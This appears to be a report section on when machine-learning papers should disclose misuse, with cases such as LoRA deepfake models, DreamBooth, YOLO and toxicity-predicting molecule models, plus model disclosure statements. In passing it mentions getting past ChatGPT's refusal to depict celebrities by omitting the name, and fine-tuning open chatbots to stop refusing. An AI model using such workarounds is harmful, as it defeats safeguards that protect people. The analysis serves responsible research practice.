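Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter of a model, which takes a great deal of memory if the model is large. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to change very few. Most of a network's parameters sit in big tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

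$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user picks. Training changes only the $2dr$ numbers in $A$ and $B$, not the $d^2$ numbers in $W_0$.

In the language model GPT-3, $d$ is 12,288, so one full matrix holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 1, the two thin matrices together hold 24,576. Adapting two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers therefore takes about 4.7 million trainable numbers, or one for every 37,000 parameters in the model. Adapted this way, GPT-3 scored 73.4% on a test of turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% after full fine-tuning, and did slightly better than full fine-tuning on two other tests.

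Hardware requirements fall much less than the parameter count suggests, because the frozen parameters still have to be held in memory. Training GPT-3 this way took 350 gigabytes instead of 1.2 terabytes, which is still far more than a home computer has. *QLoRA* (2023) reduces the memory needed for the frozen parameters by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16. For a model with 33 billion parameters, they then take up about 16.5 gigabytes instead of 66, and a single consumer graphics card is enough to fine-tune the model.

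The main text of the LoRA paper doesn't discuss misuse. The QLoRA paper calls fine-tuning "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm" but doesn't name any abuse. It argues that equal access will allow more independent analysis of language models than leaving them with large corporations that don't release their models or code. That may well be right, but it is an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and item 10 is about whether there is a path to a harm.

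Two papers that widen access to models differ in whether they mention misuse. *AQLoRA* (2026) speeds up fine-tuning on older and smaller graphics cards. Its impact statement says that this access "cuts both ways" because harmful adaptation also gets cheaper, and that the authors see no risks beyond those of efficient fine-tuning in general. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), on training models that store each parameter in two bits or fewer, lists only benefits, including making powerful language models accessible to more users. Hecht and colleagues' old reply applies here: authors who can foresee who will benefit from wider access can also foresee that some of the new users will do harm.

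### What people used LoRA for

The best-documented harmful use involves image generators, which the LoRA paper didn't test. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied fine-tuned variants of open image generators that people share on public sites. They collected every variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, where the tag in practice marks models of identifiable people. By the end of 2024, there were 34,439 of these variants, with about 14.9 million downloads, and 80% of the variants were also tagged as LoRA.

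The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two popular generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They labelled about 2,080 as deepfake models based on their names and descriptions, and 96% of these depicted women. Many variants in the study included hints of sexual use. One person depicted in a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

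These counts probably understate the problem, since they leave out anything people keep private or trade in closed groups. Uploaders can also inflate the counts by mislabeling a model or posting it on both sites. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how realistic or sexual the output is.

Hawkins and colleagues think efficient fine-tuning is the main cause of the rise. The 80% figure supports this less than it seems to, because LoRA may be just as common among harmless variants. Uploads also jumped in August 2024, three years after the LoRA paper, when Flux came out and gave people a better open model to adapt. Efficient fine-tuning and a better open model were probably both necessary. LoRA may also have made sharing easier, because a LoRA file is much smaller than a full copy of the model.

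In December 2024, 44% of the LoRA variants of Flux on Civitai targeted identifiable people. This figure measures what the users of one image site do with the method, so it doesn't establish high specificity. Specificity compares how much the method helps those users with how much it helps everyone else, including somebody who adapts a language model to summarise medical notes.

### Whether the authors could have known

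There is a case for expecting a disclosure from Hu and colleagues. Deepfakes were already notorious in 2021. Hu and colleagues also wrote that their principles apply to any network with dense layers, a standard building block, so an expert could have worked out that image generators would benefit.

The case against disclosure is stronger. Fine-tuning is so common that a method that makes it more efficient might help half of machine learning, which gives a specificity of about 2. The misuser also needed Stable Diffusion, which nobody could buy when the LoRA paper appeared because it came out only in 2022. The paper could therefore leave the misuse out. This verdict is uncomfortable because the method was later used in tens of thousands of deepfake models, but an author can apply the rule only to what people with relevant expertise would expect at the time.

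QLoRA is a closer case, but disclosure is the better choice. It let people fine-tune large language models on gaming computers instead of in data centres, which opened fine-tuning to a new kind of actor. One more sentence in the paper would have been enough to disclose that someone can fine-tune an open chatbot to stop refusing harmful requests. AQLoRA's short statement is adequate because the method extends access that people largely had already.

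A paper published today on LoRA for image generators should give a fuller disclosure that names non-consensual sexual images as well as disinformation. Open image generators already exist, the harm is documented, and the method helps a much smaller share of machine learning than LoRA in general does.

### DreamBooth

A text-to-image model can draw a dog but not one particular dog. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this by fine-tuning the model on a few photographs of a subject, labelled with a rare word that came to stand for that subject. The model also trained on its own pictures of ordinary dogs, which kept it from forgetting what other dogs look like. Users judged DreamBooth's image the better likeness 68% of the time and a rival method's 22%. An earlier method for personalising a GAN needed around 100 images and worked only on faces.

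LoRA and DreamBooth are both ways to fine-tune a model, but DreamBooth fails the test for leaving misuse out. It improves a model's ability to reproduce a subject's likeness, and a deepfake requires a convincing likeness of a real person. It also helps only people who generate images, so its specificity is about 20 under the same assumptions we used for the better image generator.

The paper tested its method on 30 subjects such as backpacks, stuffed animals, dogs and cats, but never on people. That would be the strongest argument for not disclosing misuse, since in TMLR's terms the chosen application was already harmless, but the method isn't limited to such subjects. The paper does include a short statement on societal impact, which warns that malicious people might use the images to mislead viewers.

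Later papers on personalised images mostly stay at that level. *AttnDreamBooth* (2024) mentions misleading or false information and calls for better ways to identify fakes. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) answers "Yes" to the NeurIPS question and puts the discussion in an appendix. *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) lists "misinformation, abuse and bias" in a single sentence. A few lines earlier, it explains that experts used to take a long time to place a subject in a new scene with photo-editing software, and that the authors hope to automate this. This describes well what a forger gains, and the authors could have said so in the sentence about risks.

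### Faster sampling from generative models

A diffusion model normally runs its whole network once for every step of noise removal. If each step takes a tenth of a second, a picture that needs 40 steps takes four seconds. A better sampling method produces a similar picture in fewer steps. Distillation trains a second network to do in one or a few steps what the original does in many. If four steps are enough, the picture takes 0.4 seconds.

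Such a method is like the NeurIPS optimiser in that it saves time without making the pictures better, but it helps only one family of models. If image generation accounts for five of every hundred uses, as in the earlier example, the method's specificity is 20. If it works on every diffusion model, including those that generate speech or plan a robot's movements, those models might account for a tenth of uses, which would make the specificity 10. Either figure is high enough to call for a disclosure. The same reasoning applies to a technique that speeds up training only for image generators, a case the NeurIPS examples don't settle.

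An author could object that speed hardly matters to a deceiver, since someone who wants one fake photograph of a politician can wait four seconds for it. There is also little evidence that sampling speed in particular has caused harm. The nearest case is Grok, which is estimated to have generated roughly three sexualised images a second. Fast sampling makes that cheaper, but a company with large data centres could probably produce images at that rate with a slow method.

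The objection fails when speed changes what a person can do. Live video at 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame. A generator that takes 400 milliseconds per frame can make a recording, but one that takes 40 lets its user answer questions on a video call, which is where criminals deceived the Arup employee. Speed also increases the number of clips a person can make. At the speeds in the video experiment described earlier, one graphics card makes about 20 clips an hour with the faster open model and just under two with the slower one.

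Authors should therefore disclose the possible misuse of a method of this kind, briefly if the method saves a few seconds and in more detail if it makes live impersonation possible. *OneActor* (2024), which claims to be more efficient and to keep a character more consistent from one picture to the next, does name deepfakes. It adds that the method will inherit Stable Diffusion's safeguards, such as the detection of sexual content. This is too optimistic because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, such filters are often ineffective on open models, since anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

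### Object detection and Joseph Redmon

An object detector draws a box around each thing in a picture and names it. Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which became popular because it was fast. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) reports about the same accuracy as a leading rival on one standard measure, in 51 milliseconds per image instead of 198. That is about 20 frames a second instead of five, which matters most to someone watching live video.

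The paper ends with an unusually blunt disclosure that names likely misusers of computer vision, including its own sponsors. Redmon and Farhadi hope that most people use the technology for harmless things, like counting zebras in a national park. But they note that many of the researchers work at Google and Facebook, which they expect to harvest personal data, and that the military also funds the field heavily. In a footnote, they add that the Office of Naval Research and Google paid for their work. They write that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing".

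In February 2020 Redmon tweeted, "I stopped doing CV research because I saw the impact my work was having," citing military applications and privacy. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces the tweet. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), he was responding to Roger Grosse, who had asked, during a Twitter argument about the new NeurIPS impact statements, for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its broader impacts. Grosse argued that predicting social effects takes expertise and that specialists should do it. Redmon replied that it was "a really bad argument" to leave the matter to others because it is hard.

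Some researchers thought Redmon should have stayed and used his standing to raise awareness, or moved to medical imaging. YOLO's development continued after he left, and by June other developers had released a new version (Import AI, 2020). According to his website, Redmon has since returned to computer vision at the research institute Ai2, where he works on models of the Earth's surface for environmental and humanitarian groups.

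His withdrawal is weak evidence about what authors should disclose, because an author can disclose a misuse without giving up the research.

### How often vision research leads to surveillance

Redmon relied on his own impressions. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to measure the connection in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), a version of which *Nature* published in 2025. They linked more than 19,000 papers published at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

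They first read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. In the 2023 version, 90% of these documents described technology for extracting data about people, and 68% concerned bodies or body parts such as faces. Only 1% dealt solely with non-human data. Nature Asia's summary of the later version gives 90% for the papers and 86% for the patents. According to the summary, the papers also tend to obscure the potential for surveillance, for example by describing people as "objects".

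The researchers searched the patents across the whole collection for words that indicate surveillance. Among papers that any patent cited, surveillance patents cited 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s. Patents also cited many more papers from the 2010s, so the number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840.

The 79% is easy to misread. It is a share of only the papers that patents cite. A patent counts if it contains a single indicator word, even if surveillance is one of several uses it lists. Many patents never become products, and an inventor can cite a paper without needing it. The definition of surveillance is also broad. It covers gathering any data that someone could connect to other people, so a car that detects pedestrians comes close to qualifying.

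Still, the study is good evidence of foreseeability. Kalluri and colleagues counted only uses described in the papers and patents, so an author can't dismiss them as unforeseeable misuse by bad actors. The study is weaker evidence of specificity because it covers only computer vision, and showing specificity requires a comparison with machine learning in general.

A paper that presents a fast object detector should mention surveillance, which NeurIPS lists among its examples of harmful uses. The one good argument for leaving it out is that a detector works equally well on zebras and people, and CVPR's guidelines give object recognition as an example of a general-purpose method. But CVPR is a computer-vision conference, where recognition is as basic as optimisation is at NeurIPS. Across machine learning as a whole, detection might help a tenth of all uses, which gives it a specificity of 10.

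The answer differs for other vision papers. A new image-recognition network that medical scanners, robots and photo albums could all use is much closer to the optimiser, so its authors can usually leave surveillance out. Re-identification, which means recognising the same person on different cameras, is at the other extreme because the application is inseparable from the contribution. TMLR bars authors from using DukeMTMC-ReID, a well-known dataset for this task, because its creators took it down.

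### Attacks on machine-learning systems

Attack papers show how to make a model fail or leak data. An attacker might alter a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, slip bad examples into the training data, or query a trained model until it reveals private information. Some attacks need no technical skill, such as leaving a celebrity's name out of the prompt to get past ChatGPT's refusal to depict them.

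An attack can work on every neural network and still be highly specific, because the share $s$ counts the uses that a result helps, not the networks it works on. Neither a general optimiser nor a general attack is tied to one application, but the optimiser helps people build translation systems, while the attack only helps them break, test or strengthen such systems.

One reasonable argument against publishing attacks is that a paper can give a working method to people who couldn't have invented it. The usual reply is that attackers may already know the weakness, and the system's owner can't fix it without hearing about it. Computer security researchers have settled on a compromise called responsible disclosure, in which they tell the owner first and publish later. ("Disclosure" has a different sense here than in the rest of this report.) In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS tells authors who expose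 a vulnerability in a system to follow the owner's procedures for responsible disclosure. It also expects researchers whose work could open security holes to "recommend or implement" protections.

The compromise suits ordinary software better than machine learning. A company can repair its own chatbot, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a weakness common to all neural networks has no single owner to notify. If no good defence exists, authors should say so and report whatever reduces the damage, which is more useful than a weak defence added to satisfy reviewers.

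Attacks can also protect people. A pattern on a jacket that hides its wearer from a person detector could help a demonstrator or a burglar avoid surveillance. If a self-driving car relies on the detector, the pattern could get the wearer killed. Researchers who publish a working attack should always disclose its possible misuses, including which systems it affects and how much access an attacker needs. A purely mathematical proof that some class of models must have weak points is different, because an attacker would still have to find them.

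### Models that design molecules and proteins

The standard reference on misuse in this area is a 2022 commentary by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which NeurIPS lists as further reading on the dual-use problem. It argues that drug designers want models that can predict toxicity so that they can avoid it, but a person who wanted to cause harm could use the same predictions to find toxic compounds. Removing the harmful knowledge would also remove what keeps the drugs safe, so the two are inseparable in TMLR's terms.

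The commentary reports a possibility demonstrated on a computer, not an attack. Someone with a list of predicted molecules would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill, and some of the predictions would be wrong. Dangerous chemicals are already known, so a new one may add little to what a poisoner can do. These are good reasons to think the risk from any one paper is small.

Authors should disclose the possible misuse of a method for designing molecules, because the harm could be so severe. The method's specificity is also very high, at 100 if designing molecules makes up one in a hundred uses of machine learning. A sentence that names the general kind of misuse is enough, and authors should leave out anything that would help a reader carry it out.

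For models of proteins and DNA, the worst case is a pandemic. Biologists tend to single out a small, dangerous part of dual-use research, and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) do the same for software in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They argue that evaluations should focus on capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, and should take place before a model's release. The same focus is helpful for disclosure, because saying whether a model has a particular dangerous capability is more informative than saying that biology is dual-use.

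Some developers already report specific precautions. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the 2025 DNA model's training data and said so in the paper. Readers can infer from this what the model probably can't do. The protection may not last once the model is public, because someone could fine-tune it on other data, and research on cheap fine-tuning makes that easier.

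Testing a general optimiser on a protein benchmark or on images of faces doesn't by itself create a direct path to misuse.

### What moves a result across the line

The table pairs results that look alike but get different answers.

| Can usually leave misuse out | Should disclose it | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA for language models in 2021 | LoRA for image generators today | The open model that a misuser needs now exists |
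| A cheaper way to fine-tune any model | DreamBooth | The contribution is a likeness of one subject |
| A faster way to run any network | Faster sampling for image generators | The gain goes to a small share of machine learning |
| A general image-recognition network | A fast object detector | A person can use the result to watch live video |
| A proof that weak points exist | A working attack | The misuser has nothing left to invent |
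| An optimiser tested on proteins | A model that predicts toxicity | The harmful knowledge is part of the contribution |

Whether a paper offers speed or quality doesn't decide any of these cases. Faster sampling and faster detection both call for disclosure, and faster detection can matter because of its speed. The choice of test data doesn't decide them either, since DreamBooth used pets and still had a misuse to report.

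The size of a saving doesn't determine whether these in-between results need a disclosure either. LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of thousands, but hobbyists still couldn't adapt GPT-3. QLoRA cut the memory needed to store a model's parameters by only a factor of four, and that let someone with a gaming computer adapt a large model.

Whether a paper should disclose a misuse can also change between submission and publication. If a good open image generator comes out while a fine-tuning paper is under review, a misuse that once depended on a further invention may now require only downloading the generator. The authors can then add a sentence about the misuse to the final version.

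## Writing the disclosure

An author who has found a direct path to a misuse can usually disclose it in about a hundred words. The six-step test has already produced most of the content:

- the result, stated as a change in what somebody can do
- the misuse, including who would commit it and who would suffer
- what the misuser still needs
- what the paper adds to the tools people already have
- any mitigation, or an admission that the authors know of none

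The third part needs the most care because it could turn into instructions. Authors should say what kind of thing is missing (data, hardware or skill) so that readers can judge how near the harm is, but they shouldn't explain how to get it.

One line is enough to disclose a minor misuse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models make better or worse forecasts depending on how the forecasts are scored. Its checklist answer warns that someone could use this knowledge "to adversarially choose scoring rules that hide or expose capability". Hardly any other paper would have to mention this misuse, so the line is suitably specific, though it would be better if it also named a likely misuser, such as a company choosing how to test its own model.

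### What authors have written since 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to write an impact statement. For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words.

The researchers counted 185 statements, or 10%, as opting out. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. One ambiguous statement, for example, included the phrase "brings risk" about a method but didn't identify the risk. The opt-out share would be 7% if none of the ambiguous statements were counted and 11% if all of them were, so the result doesn't depend much on these judgments.

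Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the same statements and found that they varied widely in specificity, from describing a particular consequence to mentioning only a general possibility of good or harm.

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged papers to discuss societal impact but no longer required it. Liu and colleagues found such a discussion in only 768 of that year's accepted papers, or 32.9%. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they could have missed discussions that used different wording, although they found none when they checked a dozen of the remaining papers. The figure suggests that many authors write about harm only when they have to. It doesn't show that two thirds of authors broke the disclosure rule, because many of their papers may have had no direct path to harm to disclose.

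A small survey helps explain why many statements were thin. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed it did not affect the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through social media and online groups, so they may have had stronger opinions than most researchers.

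*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines the ACL checklist answers for 1,809 main-track papers at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. Authors answered "yes" less often to the question about potential risks than to most questions about reproducibility, and the study concludes that most of them dismiss the risks of their work. Some of those dismissals may be right, since a general method does not always have a specific risk to report.

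### An image-generation paper

The example disclosures in this section, including their numbers, are fictional. The first pair is for a paper on making generated faces look more realistic.

| Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|
| Like all generative models, our method could be misused by malicious actors to create deepfakes. We urge the community to develop better safeguards. | Our method gives generated faces consistent lighting. People and some detectors look for lighting errors to spot fakes, so a fraudster or harasser could use the method to make a more convincing photograph of a real person, including a sexual one. They would need photographs of the victim and one graphics card. Free tools already make such images, but in our test viewers caught 61% of fakes from the best of them and 48% of ours. We are releasing a detector that caught 93% of our images and wrongly flagged 4% of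 real photographs. |

The poor version is true, but it would be just as true of any other paper on image generation. The better version identifies the flaw that the method removes, so people who detect fakes know they can no longer rely on that flaw. It also compares the method with existing tools, so readers can see how much easier the deception becomes. Authors who haven't tested their images on viewers can say so in a few words.

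Stock warnings like the poor version were common in 2021. In a random sample of 231 impact discussions, Liu and colleagues found that 14% mentioned malicious users. Authors often named the same few misuses, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. An author can check for this by asking whether the disclosure would fit the closest competing paper unchanged. If it would, it doesn't yet describe what the new result does.

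Other authors attributed the risk to their subfield as a whole. One paper on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, acknowledged that such methods have problems with fairness and privacy, but said the work was "not expected to introduce new negative societal impact beyond what is already known". Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same defence in the 2020 statements. It can fairly describe a small advance in a general method, but it doesn't justify leaving the risks out of a paper on image generation.

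### A fine-tuning paper

The second pair is for a method that lets people fine-tune a large language model on a gaming computer.

| Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|
| Our method democratises access to large language models and lets researchers with few resources take part in AI. As with any technology, users should take care to apply it ethically. | Our method fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter language model on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. The best earlier method needed a 48-gigabyte card, which most people would have to rent. Someone could use ours to retrain an open chatbot so that it stops refusing harmful requests, such as writing scam messages to a particular victim. They would still need an open model and some training examples. We know of no reliable way to prevent this once a developer has published a model's parameters. Developers should assume before publishing that people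 can remove the refusals at home. |

The poor version presents wider access as purely beneficial and anything that goes wrong as the fault of unnamed users. The better version explains who gains access and what some of them could do with it. It offers no mitigation, but developers of open models can use the information when deciding what to publish. The authors could add a sentence on the benefits, as long as they keep the rest.

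In the 2021 sample, 36% of the discussions covered positive impacts, although NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. Most of these also mentioned harms, but some gave only benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* reports a similar emphasis on positive impacts in 2020, when the average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude because "positive" also has technical meanings in machine learning.

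Liu and colleagues found that authors who gave users the responsibility often asked for "caution" or "care" and offered little further guidance. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers in companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, and many thought that product teams should deal with any harm. They reasonably complained that they often didn't know whether or how a product team would use their research, which is a good excuse for failing to prevent a misuse. They still have little excuse for failing to describe it, since a product team can't act on a risk that nobody has mentioned.

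Some researchers stay silent even when they have thought of a misuse. One junior interviewee was working on a face-swapping algorithm and worried about what users, especially those under 18, might do with it. The interviewee didn't raise the concern because they didn't want to be "a buzz killer" in front of an enthusiastic manager.

### An optimiser paper

For a generic optimiser, the poor version is the one that says more about misuse.

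| Poor version, in the conclusion | Better version, in the checklist only |
|---|---|
| By making training faster, our optimiser could help malicious actors to create deepfakes, spread disinformation, conduct surveillance and develop weapons. We call on policymakers to act. | No. The optimiser shortened training by about 30% on all six kinds of network we tried, and we know of no harmful use that it helps more than others. It needs as much memory as AdamW, so it does not let people train models on hardware that was too small before. |

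Any optimiser paper could include the poor version. The better version leaves misuse out for two reasons that a reviewer can check against the experiments: the gain is about the same everywhere, and the method doesn't open training to a new kind of actor. If the optimiser had saved 30% on most networks and 80% on image generators, the authors couldn't have given the first reason and would have had to consider a disclosure.

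The better version starts with "No" because NeurIPS reserves "N/A" for work with no societal impact. A few papers fit that description, and their authors should justify the answer by the result, not the type of paper. "This work is theoretical" is a weak justification because some theory quickly leads to usable methods. A stronger answer would be "N/A. We prove that a known bound cannot be improved, and the proof gives no method that anyone could run."

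Authors in these areas have often relied on the weaker reason. In 2020, authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, compared with 2% of applications papers. In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, some authors reasoned that their work had no consequences because it was theoretical, while others discussed possible consequences anyway. In the 2021 sample, 7.8% of the discussions included the claim that theoretical work has no societal impact.

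A high opt-out rate in optimisation can be appropriate, because the direct-path rule would excuse many of those papers. More surprisingly, three quarters of theory authors wrote something in 2020 even though NeurIPS had told them they could decline. They may have felt obliged to find something to say, which would encourage speculation like that in the poor version.

ICML provides a ready-made statement that lets authors avoid naming any specific consequence of their work. The 2026 version begins, "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." It then says that the work could have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Before authors use the statement, ICML encourages them to consider whether anything deserves more discussion. There seems to be no published count of how many authors use it.

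The ICML statement suits the optimiser paper fairly well. But authors can copy it without looking for a misuse, and readers can't distinguish them from authors who looked carefully and found none. An author can fix this by adding a reason, such as "because the saving was similar on every kind of network we tested". Adding a reason wouldn't make the statement suitable for the image-generation or fine-tuning paper, because each has a specific misuse to disclose.

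### Wording a mitigation

In its 2026 template, which *Express Language Modeling* (2026) reproduces, NeurIPS says that authors "could" discuss mitigations such as gated release, monitoring for misuse, publishing defences along with attacks, and tracking how a system changes as it learns from feedback. ICML goes further and strongly encourages authors to propose mitigations whenever feasible.

A useful description of a mitigation covers who does what, whether they have done it yet and what it fails to stop.

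| Mitigation | Vague wording | Useful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gated release | We will release the model responsibly. | We send the parameters to researchers who tell us their institution and purpose. A recipient could still pass them on. |
| Defence | Future work should develop detectors. | We are releasing a detector with the model. We have not tested it on images that a social network has compressed. |
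| Monitoring | Misuse should be monitored. | Our staff review requests to the online service that name a real person. They cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. |

Without the limits in the right-hand column, readers may assume that the mitigation has solved the problem. The limits also help whoever works on the next defence.

Few authors wrote anything like this in 2021. In the sample of 231, 11% proposed a mitigation and five papers (2.2%) implemented one. One of those five addressed the environmental impact of training rather than misuse, by making the computation more efficient.

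The proposals also varied in quality. One paper warned that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It proposed ensuring that the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts", but didn't say who should ensure this, and nobody could do it for a published algorithm. Another paper, on a method for hospitals, listed technical settings, such as a deeper network, that hospitals could apply directly to reduce the risk of an attack on patients' privacy.

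### Where to put it

NeurIPS lets authors choose where to put the disclosure. Among the 2021 papers that discussed impacts, 80.7% did so in the main text and 28.9% in the appendix; some did both.

The main text is the better place to disclose a real misuse, because more people read it. The review *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) complains that NeurIPS has moved the subject into a "long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach a paper's readers. NeurIPS does publish the checklist, but at the back of the paper. Authors can instead write the disclosure in the main text and use the checklist answer only to say where it is. If space is short, they can name the misuse in one sentence next to the relevant result and put the details in an appendix. For example, a reader who has just seen that viewers mistake most of a model's images for photographs will understand the warning immediately.

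ICML papers put the statement in its own section at the end, before the references. Starting in 2026, ICML also publishes the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, so readers can see whether the authors disclosed a misuse from the start or only after review.

### Guides and templates

In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, 92% of respondents said that examples of impact statements would have helped them most. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* likewise recommends that conferences show authors excellent statements from earlier years. But one survey respondent expected statements to become a formality once people could take "inspiration" from old ones. An author who copies phrases from the fictional examples above without running the comparisons will also produce a stock disclosure, just of a new kind.

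The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a guide for NeurIPS authors in 2020. Its "impact stack" arranges research in layers, from theory to applications that affect people. Authors find the layer their work belongs to and trace its influence through the later layers to society. An author with a new way to fine-tune image generators might trace it to tools for personalised pictures, and from there to sexual images of real people.

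The stack helps an author find possible harms but not decide which ones to disclose. A generic optimiser influences every later layer, so its author could trace it to every harm that machine learning causes. The author therefore also needs the specificity test to narrow the list.

Of the 25 industry researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed, 16 said they began to think about the impact statement only when the paper deadline was close. All but two confused effects on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. An author who confuses these could write carefully about consent forms without considering misuse.

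Deng and colleagues designed a template to address these problems, with help from the interviewees and 16 specialists. It gives examples and guiding questions for each kind of impact. Researchers can fill in the parts in any order, because many of them moved back and forth between considering the people affected and the possible harms. They can also return to the template as the project develops.

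Some evidence suggests that this kind of prompting works. One interviewee in computational biology could think only of bioweapons and saw no need to worry about them, since the government would notice. While working through the template, the same person found ways people could misuse the research by accident. But the evidence is limited to surveys and interviews from a week-long trial with 15 interns at one company. The researchers didn't analyse what the interns wrote, because that could have revealed unpublished projects, so the trial can't show whether the template leads to better disclosures.

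*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests that conferences could collect the ethics statement with the abstract, a week before the full paper is due. Authors would then think about the statement earlier, but they would have to update it if the final experiments changed the result.

### Language-model assistants

A language model can read a draft disclosure in seconds, so an author in a hurry may turn to one for help. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested this kind of help at NeurIPS 2024. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, and GPT-4 compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Only the authors saw the results.

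About 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant found it useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. Every author received advice to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, which makes it hard to know which warnings to take seriously. The most common type of feedback on each question was generic advice. When the researchers ran the assistant several times on the same paper, its scores for the code of ethics question varied about as much as they did between papers.

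Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant twice, and for three of them they changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "Yes" between submissions. The assistant may have reminded them of an impact they had overlooked, but Goldberg and colleagues can't show that it caused the changes, and a different answer doesn't prove that the paper's discussion improved. Over half of the justifications that authors rewrote more than doubled in length. The researchers also found that an author could get more lenient scores by having a language model rewrite the justifications, so a conference that relied on such an assistant might reward fluent answers over accurate ones.

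GPT-4 is now an old model, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that some models still fall back on stock phrases when they review papers. It searched reviews of ICLR papers for criticisms that would fit almost any paper, such as a request for "more comprehensive analysis". A Llama model used each phrase for between 9 and 37 of 50 papers, and a GPT model used each for between 0 and 8. No phrase appeared more than 14 times in 192 human reviews. A Qwen model also filled the ethics field with long explanations of why a paper needed no ethics review, when a few words would have been enough.

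An author who asks such a model to write the whole disclosure may therefore get the poor version of the image-generation example, only better written. The model also can't accurately report how many viewers the images fooled unless the author ran that test and supplied the result. It is safer to ask the model for a list of possible misuses, discard those that would apply to any paper, and write the disclosure from the experiments. The author can then rewrite or cut any sentence that would also be true of a competing paper.

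## How reviewers judge what was disclosed or left out

A reviewer with doubts about a disclosure can accept it, ask the authors for more text, or flag the paper for ethics review. When a paper omits a direct path to a misuse, asking for more text is usually the right choice, because the authors can fix the problem in two sentences. Most of the evidence on how consistently reviewers judge disclosures concerns flags, and it suggests that reviewers are not very consistent.

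### From the checklist answer to a decision

The reviewer starts with the authors' answer to item 10 and any passage it points to. The reviewer can tell little from the answer alone, because "yes" may lead only to a stock warning about malicious actors, and "no" is the best answer for a paper on a plain optimiser. The reviewer then applies the six-step test to the paper's main result and compares the outcome with what the authors wrote.

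| What the reviewer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The result helps no harmful use more than it helps machine learning in general | No comment, even if the paper never mentions misuse |
| The paper has a direct path to a misuse and describes it specifically | No comment, or a word of credit |
| The paper has a direct path but omits it or covers it with a stock warning | Ask for text that names the misuse |
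| The possible harm is severe, or the reviewer can't tell whether a safeguard is adequate | Flag the paper and give the reason |

Reviewers who ask for added text about misuse should name the misuse. "Please discuss the ethical implications" invites a generic statement that doesn't help readers. A better request, for an imaginary paper on voice cloning, would be: "Your method copies a voice from five seconds of audio instead of ten minutes. Please say who could misuse this, and whether existing detectors catch the output." A reviewer who can't name a misuse that the result specifically helps probably has no grounds for asking.

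Reviewers can make such a request on the review form. One question in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) is whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and potential negative impact of their work. Reviewers write "yes" or make constructive suggestions.

The scoring scale on the same form is less helpful. The two highest scores are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", while the description of the lowest score lists unaddressed ethical considerations among the example reasons for strong rejection. Read literally, the scale would let a reviewer give the lowest score to an image-generation paper that doesn't mention deepfakes. That would conflict with the assurance that a "no" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, so it makes more sense to keep the lowest score for problems authors can't fix by adding text, such as data collected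 without consent.

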